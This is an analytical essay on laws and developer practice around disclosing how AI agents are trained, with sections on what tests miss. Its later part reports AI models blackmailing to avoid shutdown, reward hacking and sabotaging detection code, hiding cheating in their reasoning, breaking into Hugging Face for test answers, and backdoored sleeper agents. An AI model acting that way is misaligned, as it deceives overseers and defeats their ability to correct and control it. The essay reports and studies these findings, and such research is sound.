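AB 2013 comes closer to training than SB 53 does. It has no computing threshold and applies to generative AI systems that developers have released since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians, free or for money. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It must cover:

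1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
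8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose;
10. the period of data collection, and whether it is continuing;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation.

AB 2013 exempts systems whose only purpose is security, systems for operating aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI is challenging it in *xAI v. Bonta*.

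The list works well for a collection of books or web pages but is harder to apply to the invented agent. The 12,000 recorded sessions are clearly covered, because AB 2013 defines training to include fine-tuning. But the definition doesn't mention reinforcement learning, and the law, like the EU's Form, doesn't specify whether the 40,000 tasks count as data or as software that the developer can leave out.

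AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data, but explaining why is optional. It's also unclear which methods of training agents count. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Giving a language model 100 handwritten tasks and asking for thousands of similar ones would fit this definition. A developer that only asked the model to invent tasks could argue that it had no seed data. The attempts an agent makes during reinforcement learning fit the definition even less well, although the agent learns from them.

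The developer can also choose how finely to divide its data. It could describe everything together:

"Our datasets contain trillions of data points, mostly text and code, from public, licensed and synthetic sources. We filtered them to improve their quality."

Or it could add a separate entry for the tasks:

"We used about 40,000 command-line tasks, written by a language model, to teach the model to operate a computer. We removed tasks that appeared impossible."

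The longer entry is close to level 2, and a customer could learn something useful from it about what the agent had practised. The shorter entry obscures the tasks by grouping them with trillions of pieces of text. Neither mentions the software tests that scored the agent, because none of the twelve items is about scoring. A developer might treat "pass" and "fail" as labels on the data and describe them under the fourth item, but would have little reason to. AB 2013 therefore does little to help readers who want to know what behaviour the developer rewarded, or imitators.

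### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill put broad duties on developers without being specific enough. She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. They brought the law into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

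New York's law has the same threshold, revenue limit and transparency report contents as California's. The New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same ten matters for the safety framework, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. Neither state's list includes training methods.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The state makes the final decision on how often developers must submit summaries about internal use. The public can't obtain the incident reports or the summaries through a records request.

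Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with their names, offices, main owners and contacts. Another section of the law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the state to publish a list of the companies that have filed. The registration website opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, state Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

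The most important difference for training disclosure is that New York's regulator can make further rules. The state legislature authorised the new office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The law gives examples, such as information after an incident, but the list isn't exhaustive. The office could try to require a confidential description of how developers train agents, perhaps one like the EU's. Developers would probably argue that such a rule went beyond the law's purpose.

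### Federal attempts to override state laws

No federal statute had pre-empted (overridden) these laws by the end of November 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could remove much of what California now requires.

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these steps and EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law. The courts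 haven't settled the question. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly about risk transparency and incident reporting. A summary that Trahan published on 19 November proposes a minimum standard instead, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. Someone would then have to decide whether a state law that required more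 disclosure about training was more protective, and people who think publishing training methods is dangerous would say it wasn't.

### The terminal agent under four laws

Suppose the invented agent took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, its developer has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU's Code, and New York's law is in force. The developer releases the agent without an open-source licence and does only what it must:

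| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | Most detail about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | A summary of training content; in some cases, a summary of risks and safeguards | On request, about 600 words on the stages of training and the reasons for them; a Model Report with a high-level account of training and plans for six months | Public: level 1. Officials: levels 2 and 3 |
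| SB 53 | The safety framework; release date, languages, outputs, uses and restrictions; summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | None |
| AB 2013 | Sources, size, types and processing of datasets; whether it used synthetic data | Nothing more | Public: level 1, or close to level 2 if the developer lists the tasks separately |
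| RAISE Act | The same as under SB 53, plus the developer's name on a list | The same summaries; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours; owners and contacts | None, unless the state adds a rule |

A reader who combined everything in the public column might still not learn that the developer had used software tests to score the agent, and a competitor would be no closer to reproducing the training. As they stand, these laws therefore conflict very little with the case for withholding training methods.

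### Promises and practice

Critics object that a safety framework describes what a company promises to do, which may differ from what it does. The company also chooses the promises, because SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to each of the ten matters but sets no standard for any of them. A developer can later weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The gap between promises and practice is widest in training, because a company could publish an excellent framework and still reward its agent for cheating.

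Supporters usually reply that publication turns a promise into a legal duty. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked mainly embarrassment. Now a large developer in California can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason, and because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. They also argue that California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment.

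The promises do now have legal force, but the penalties are small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. Under the EU's 3% limit, the same company could pay 600 times as much for similar neglect of its paperwork. SB 53's penalties also apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

The threat of a penalty also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are hard to break. One early dispute was over what a company's framework required. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that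 OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded, that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the company had complied with the law.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because it could compare two public documents, the framework and OpenAI's account of the release. Nobody outside a company can make the same comparison for training. If the invented developer promised never to train its agent with tests the agent could cheat, an outsider would need to see the tests to check that promise. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to show them to anyone.

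## What developers publish and what they keep back

Because the laws require so little, developers mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public about how they train agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their leading models without releasing the weights. They publish long system cards and similar documents that contain very little about the training method. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu let anyone download their models and have published technical reports that describe agent training over many pages.

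### How the closed developers stopped publishing methods

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It first acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper about the model and released a small version, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and released a model of the same size, using the paper, other published code and about $50,000 of cloud computing.

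OpenAI had described GPT-2's training method while holding back the model, but four years later it sold access to GPT-4 and held back the method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes only a level 1 disclosure: OpenAI trained the model to predict text and then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the score comes from people's preferences between answers. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, architecture, hardware, compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but he expected this to change. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

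Anthropic explained its policy the same month in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It publishes safety research but generally withholds research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress.

Google DeepMind kept publishing freely for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its internal review and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Some researchers said the company had also blocked a paper whose results made its Gemini model look bad beside a rival's. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. A six-month embargo protects a commercial lead but does little to keep a dangerous method away from people who can wait.

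### The training sections of system cards

System cards have become very long, but not because developers write more about training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, has more than 200 pages, and the section on training data and process fills less than one. Most of that section is about pretraining data and how Anthropic's web crawler behaves. Only one sentence covers post-training. In it, Anthropic writes that it used "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model an assistant with the values in its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The sentence doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so the section doesn't reach even level 1 on that subject.

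Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, part of a series of detailed reviews of these cards, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the new card's training section and earlier ones. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the earlier Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

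The alignment chapter of the Fable 5.1 card discloses much more. During reinforcement learning, some computer-use environments inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company audited every environment of this type and removed the faulty ones from later runs, which suggests that the released model had already trained on them. Anthropic also looked for cases where the model remarked during training that it was being graded, and found more in agentic coding environments than in those meant to teach alignment.

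These passages reach level 2, and parts of them level 3. They name some types of environment, describe a fault in the scoring and explain what Anthropic did about it. They omit the number of environments, their share of training and how the graders worked. Anthropic disclosed all this because something had gone wrong, and the public might never have learned that the environments existed if they had worked as intended.

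OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses reinforcement learning more directly in its training section, but in no more detail. Two paragraphs cover both data and training. They explain that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. This level 1 disclosure names no tasks, environments or scoring rules, and most of the text applies to any of OpenAI's reasoning models.

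OpenAI describes its safety training in more detail elsewhere in the card. It trained the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to make it resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. In one set of tests, OpenAI took half of the attacks from a different attacker that had not generated training data, to check whether the resistance carried over. It also built protections for users under 18 into post-training and trained the model to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as high-risk. These descriptions reach level 2 and sometimes level 3. The EU's Code of Practice has the same imbalance between safety training and other training.

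Six days after it published the card, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter to clarify which tests it had built after training, and how one of them related both to training and to the Hugging Face attack. A model that does well on a test similar to its training exercises may have learned only those exercises, so a good result on an unfamiliar test is better evidence of how it will behave in use. A developer therefore can't fully explain its safety results without saying something about training.

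OpenAI's marketing adds a little detail. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company on "targeted training for professional environments" and reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas. The quotation gives customers a vague idea of the tasks the model was trained on, which the card's training section does not.

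Google names more kinds of data. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Google used new reinforcement learning techniques with data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, and gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. This is a partial level 2 disclosure, because it covers the types of task but not how Google scored them. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a predecessor of the current Gemini 4, divides the post-training data into instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. So many models use these three kinds of data that listing them reveals hardly anything about Gemini 3 Pro.

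Practically the same sentence about post-training data appears in the summary of training content that Google prepared under EU law for Gemma 4, a quite different, open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all later releases in its lifecycle. If GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, counts as such a release, OpenAI considers the September summary a sufficient description of the newer model's data.

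### The reports of open-weight developers

Developers that release their models' weights have no more legal duty to explain their training than developers that don't, and they may have less under the EU's open-source exemption. Some explain it anyway. The three reports below date from 2025, and each company has released newer models since.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its agent trained on about 50,000 web-search tasks, 25,000 coding tasks, 6,000 tasks that involved running short programs and 4,000 general tasks in simulated environments. DeepSeek outlines how it produced each type and scored attempts, gives reasons for its changes to the reinforcement learning algorithm, and prints an example of a generated task. It also says that post-training took more than 10% as much computing as pretraining. Most of this is level 3, and the task counts are level 4. The printed example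 is a tiny piece of level 5, but DeepSeek didn't release the full set of environments and graders, so another team would have to build its own.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) is at about the same level. It describes how Moonshot used more than 20,000 simulated tools and more than 3,000 real ones to generate practice sessions for the model. It also explains how another model checked those sessions against written criteria, and which kinds of task Moonshot then used for reinforcement learning. Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* (2025) compares how several training choices affected the results. Zhipu also released slime, the software it uses to run reinforcement learning, so it reached level 5 for its training software but not for its tasks.

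| Model | Reinforcement learning in the document's account of training | What else the developer discloses about it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not mentioned | Levels 2 and 3, on faults in environments |
| GPT-6 Astra | Level 1 | Levels 2 and 3, on safety training |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Level 1, with broad types of data | A partial level 2 for the earlier Deep Think model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Level 3, with some level 4 | One example of a task |
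| Kimi K2 | Level 3, with some level 4 | |
| GLM-4.5 | Level 3, with some level 4 | The training software, at level 5 |

The open-weight reports give less detail on safety than system cards do. Moonshot and Zhipu cover safety testing only briefly, and DeepSeek's report is almost entirely about methods and performance. None of the three reports examines the training environments for faults as Anthropic did when its model learned to guess credentials. Someone building an agent would learn more from the Chinese reports, but the American cards are usually the better source on how an agent might misbehave.

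A company can also publish some of its work and withhold the rest. Amazon withholds the weights of its leading Nova models, but its *Rufus-Air* team published its post-training methods in detail.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model.) The researchers check what each company has published about its main model against a list of 100 items and award a point for each item on which the information is good enough. The items cover how the company built the model, what it can do, and how the company distributes it and monitors its use.

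Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the ten companies in the first edition averaged 37 points, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

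Companies changed less than the drop from 58 to 40 suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new items, made several old ones stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. All four scored below the average.

Companies can also raise their scores by submitting reports on their own models. In 2024 every company did so, and these reports contained new public information on an average of 16.6 items. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that only seven of the 13 companies submitted reports in 2025, and that researchers wrote the reports on the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. The seven averaged 54 points and the six averaged 25. Some of this gap probably exists because companies with little to hide have more reason to submit a report.

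Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, despite the stricter items. Some individual scores changed much more. AI21 Labs, a small Israeli developer, rose from 25 to 66. Meta, which published a long paper about Llama 2 but no technical report for Llama 4, fell from 54 to 31. Both Llama models had downloadable weights, so releasing weights does not guarantee that a developer will disclose other information.

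Companies score poorly on the items about training. In 2024 they earned 46% of the points for what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing, compared with 61% for information about the model itself and 65% for its distribution and use. Wan and colleagues found that training data and computing were still among the least disclosed subjects in 2025, along with how people use the models and the effects of that use.

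For agent training, the scores are a poor guide. On one item, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, developers report which of seven methods they use to obtain data, such as crawling the web, licensing data, paying people to create it or generating it with models. Google's answer begins with web crawling and licensing. The developer of the invented terminal agent could truthfully answer that it crawled the web and generated some data with models, without mentioning the terminal or the software tests.

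The 2025 edition scored OpenAI on o3 and DeepSeek on DeepSeek-R1, two models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had published a detailed account of how it trained R1, and OpenAI had published nothing similar about o3. OpenAI still scored 35 to DeepSeek's 32, because most of the 100 items are about other things. The models scored are also old by now, including Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so the 2025 edition can't show whether the companies' practice has changed since.

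### Competition or safety

Critics often argue that closed developers keep their methods secret mainly to protect their market position. Sutskever's ranking of the two reasons in 2023 supports them, at least for GPT-4, and so does some of what companies leave out today. A developer worried only about imitators could safely publish a short description at level 2, because knowing that an agent practised software repair and was scored by automated tests would save a competent team very little work. But the training sections for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra give less detail than that. A list of task types would be more useful to a competitor trying to guess the company's plans than to an imitator.

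Anthropic's instructions for reviewing its own card also suggest a commercial motive. The company gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal discussions and asked it whether the alignment chapter for Fable 5.1 was fair. In the instructions, Anthropic said it didn't want to publish competitively sensitive information, anything that drew undue attention to ways of misusing the new model, or claims it couldn't yet support. It cited information hazards only for the second restriction. Training methods would fit more naturally under the first, since they aren't ways of misusing the finished model. Mythos 5 judged the chapter accurate and unusually candid, but had reservations about what Anthropic had selected. Since it worked under the same restrictions, its approval doesn't show whether they were too broad.

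Developers reply that safety has become a stronger reason to withhold methods as models have improved. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, for example with pretraining pipelines or the design of AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that recent models can speed up their own development. If that is a reason to restrict what a model will explain, it is also a reason not to publish the same know-how in a paper. However, Anthropic added in the same passage that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. The limit therefore served both safety and competitive purposes, and the users it affected might not have noticed it. Anthropic later revised the passage.

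Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it can let a competitor copy abilities without knowing how the original was trained. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats such copying as a safety issue with implications for national security, and argues that keeping the exact text of its models' written reasoning private is especially important for cyber safety. This argument is more specific than the GPT-4 report's general mention of safety, because it identifies both the material to protect and the kind of harm. But the reasoning text would also help an ordinary competitor, so OpenAI would have a reason to hide it even if it were harmless.

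Among the closed developers, Anthropic has the stated policy that best matches its training sections. It said in 2023 that it wouldn't publish work on capabilities, and it hasn't explained how it trains its agents to be capable. The policy was meant to avoid speeding up AI progress, but Anthropic has since released some of the most capable models in the world, and each release gives competitors a new standard to beat. Anthropic could reply that it needs leading models to do useful safety research and to fund it, and that publishing its methods would speed up competitors even more.

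Open developers have commercial motives too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that closed technology gives a company only a temporary advantage. He said DeepSeek's lasting value lies in its staff and what they learn, and that openness helped attract talented people. DeepSeek's practice fits this view, since it publishes its ideas while its engineers keep the experience and most of the environments. Moonshot and Zhipu say they release their models to help research on agents, and their reports give researchers something to work with. But companies trying to catch up also gain users and attention by giving models away. They can also stop explaining their methods at any time, as Meta did with Llama 4.

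An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer withheld a method for safety or to protect itself from competitors, because the same details would help both a competitor and someone building a dangerous agent. But a developer concerned only with safety should be willing to show its methods to a regulator that can keep them secret, while one that mainly fears competitors would gain nothing and risk a leak. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers are sharing more information privately. The organisation, which brings together companies and civil society groups, objects that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does.

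## The argument for requiring disclosure

Supporters of mandatory disclosure don't have to show that openness is good in general. They have to show that people outside a company can't judge an agent properly without knowing something about its training, and that they won't learn enough unless a law requires it. The argument has four premises:

1. Tests of a finished model can't settle how it will behave in other situations.
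2. Facts about how the developer trained the model help to predict that behaviour.
3. Developers won't reliably volunteer those facts.
4. Someone outside the company can use them.

If all four premises are true, a disclosure law would give somebody useful information they would otherwise lack. How much detail the law should require, and for whom, depends on which facts the premises hold for.

### What tests leave open

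*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research on models that give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, cites a well-known example. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin but always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin. A tester who kept the coin in its usual place could run thousands of levels without noticing the difference, but someone who knew where the coin had been during training would think of moving it.

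Even an agent that passes a long series of tests may fail in use. Suppose the invented terminal agent completes 1,000 test tasks without tampering with a file it should leave alone. An agent that tampers in 0.3% of tasks would have about a one in 20 chance of the same result. If customers gave that agent a million tasks a day, it would tamper about 3,000 times a day, assuming their tasks resemble the tests.

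A model may also cheat to get a good score. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get the answers to a test OpenAI was giving them, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for that test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so the break-in doesn't show how often the released product would do this, either.

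Anthropic has measured how misleading a score can be. Its earlier models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this out. The tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time.

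The team first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 sessions in which it had resisted temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. Training on sessions in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

Anthropic's training on test-like dilemmas almost solved the problem as measured by these tests, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The team then tried training on a set of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. This set was 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like dilemmas and improved the test score about as much. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Two models with nearly the same test score can therefore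 behave differently elsewhere, depending on how the developer trained them.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

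Better tests would help, and a critic could argue that they are the remedy, since Anthropic found the problem with another test. But the audits were informative only because Anthropic hadn't trained the model on anything like them, and an outsider can't know that without knowing something about the training. A developer that had also trained on audit-like cases could publish two excellent scores and still have the same problem. OpenAI's correction about which tests in its GPT-6 Astra card it had built after training matters for the same reason.

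### What facts about training add

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the blackmail. Nearly all the environments Anthropic used to teach Claude 4 to avoid harm were chats without tools. This training had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not adequately cover the model's behavior as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to these environments made the model improve faster on the tests, even though the tasks never required the tools.

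"Our safety training consisted almost entirely of chats" is a level 2 fact. Anyone who had read it when Claude 4 came out would have had good reason to test the model harder as an agent.

That is easier to see in hindsight, though. The researchers started with three possible explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour in its safety training, bad habits might have carried over from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had gaps. Even with complete access to the model and its data, they needed experiments to choose between the three. An outsider with a short description would have had something to investigate, but not enough to predict the behaviour.

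Even an expert reading a description of the training data would probably not see that some details matter until someone ran the experiment. To make the advice conversations, Anthropic had a model draft each answer and then rewrite it to fit the company's constitution. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the tests instead of about 1%.

Cheating during training is a more useful warning sign. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write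 software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training on chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Someone who saw only the chat results would have trusted the model too much. If they had also known that it had learned to cheat and had since been trained only on chats, they would have known to test it on agentic tasks too.

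The researchers made cheating more likely than normal, so their figures don't predict the results of an ordinary training run. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The fact that a model learned to cheat is therefore a reason to investigate, but an investigator would also need the instructions that came with the tasks, which are level 3 information or finer.

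### When a grader reads the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning is a reasonably accurate account of what the model is doing. Training can make the reasoning unreliable if the grader sees it as well as the result.

Suppose the invented agent attempts a task twice, and both times it edits the tests instead of fixing the bug. In the first attempt it writes that it is going to edit the tests. In the second it writes only that it is clearing up the last few errors. The grader reads the reasoning and catches the cheating only in the first attempt, so it awards 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. Under the update rule described earlier, the first attempt gets a value of −0.5 and the second +0.5, so training shifts the model towards the second, in which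 it still cheats but doesn't say so.

If the grader had seen only the files, it would have given both attempts the same score, and neither would have had any effect. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately produced the harmful version. They penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, and it kept cheating but hid its intentions.

In 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally let graders read the reasoning of some released models while training them. The online summary *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* dates the disclosure to 7 May and lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models among those affected. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The nonprofit Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's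 analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A law could reasonably require developers to report this. It affects how far anyone can rely on the model's reasoning, including in later safety tests that use it as evidence. An outsider would struggle to discover it from the finished model, because reasoning that hides a problem looks much like reasoning with no problem to hide. The invented developer could report it in two sentences: "In 8% of training tasks, the grader could read the model's reasoning and scored it for clarity. We discovered this after release and found no change in how often our monitor caught cheating."

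The EU's Code wouldn't clearly require those sentences. It asks developers to report when a model's reasoning has become harder to read, and a developer that found no such change could say it had nothing to report.

### Hidden loyalties

Supporters also point to the danger of concentrated power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that a company's leaders, or someone else with enough access, could secretly train AI systems to serve them. If governments and armies came to depend on such systems, the people who controlled them might be able to seize power with very little human help.

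A hidden loyalty could be hard to find by testing. Suppose someone at the invented developer adds 200 tasks to the 40,000, and the agent passes each one only if it leaves a way into any server belonging to a particular ministry. The agent behaves perfectly on every other computer. A tester who didn't know which ministry to name would probably see nothing wrong.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built models with this kind of trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained the models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

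Seeing how a model was trained may help auditors find hidden goals. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. With so few teams, and with weights and data always given together, the experiment can't show how much the data contributed. The hidden goal was also to produce whatever scoring models rate highly, which is very different from loyalty to a person.

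Nobody who had added those 200 tasks would mention them in a transparency report, so a published description at level 2 or 3 offers little protection. Ruling out a hidden loyalty requires outside assessors who can search the actual tasks and graders, at level 5, and check that the released model came from the training they inspected. A required description is less useful, but it gives employees a written account to compare with what they know, and so gives a potential whistleblower something definite to report.

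This argument for disclosure is more speculative than the others because the evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately altered. But the harm would be extreme, and voluntary disclosure would be least useful against it, because the people best placed to cause the harm would also be deciding what to disclose.

### What developers volunteer

Developers sometimes volunteer important facts about training, even embarrassing ones, and some of the best evidence above comes from these disclosures. Anthropic named Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the two released models it had trained on test-like dilemmas. OpenAI admitted its mistake with graders and welcomed outside review.

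The argument for requiring disclosure assumes that developers don't reliably disclose their training methods voluntarily. Leading developers write very little about training in their system cards, and companies averaged only 40 points out of 100 in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index. A developer that doesn't say whether graders read the model's reasoning during training may have avoided that mistake, made it, or never checked.

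A company that admits a fault may also look worse than a competitor that has the same fault and keeps quiet. A legal duty on all developers to disclose would remove this disadvantage, so the more open companies have a reason to support it.

Recent incidents concern what agents did, not how developers trained them, but they provide indirect evidence of how well voluntary reporting works when the news is bad. The best-known complaint came from Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it. He said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

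The complaint is partly right. OpenAI did announce its role in a blog post on 21 July, and Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, said in Fortune that the post had an innocuous title for such important news. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) explains that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Benifei was therefore wrong about the officials, unless OpenAI told the office only after publishing the post. The public and other politicians did depend on the company's own account.

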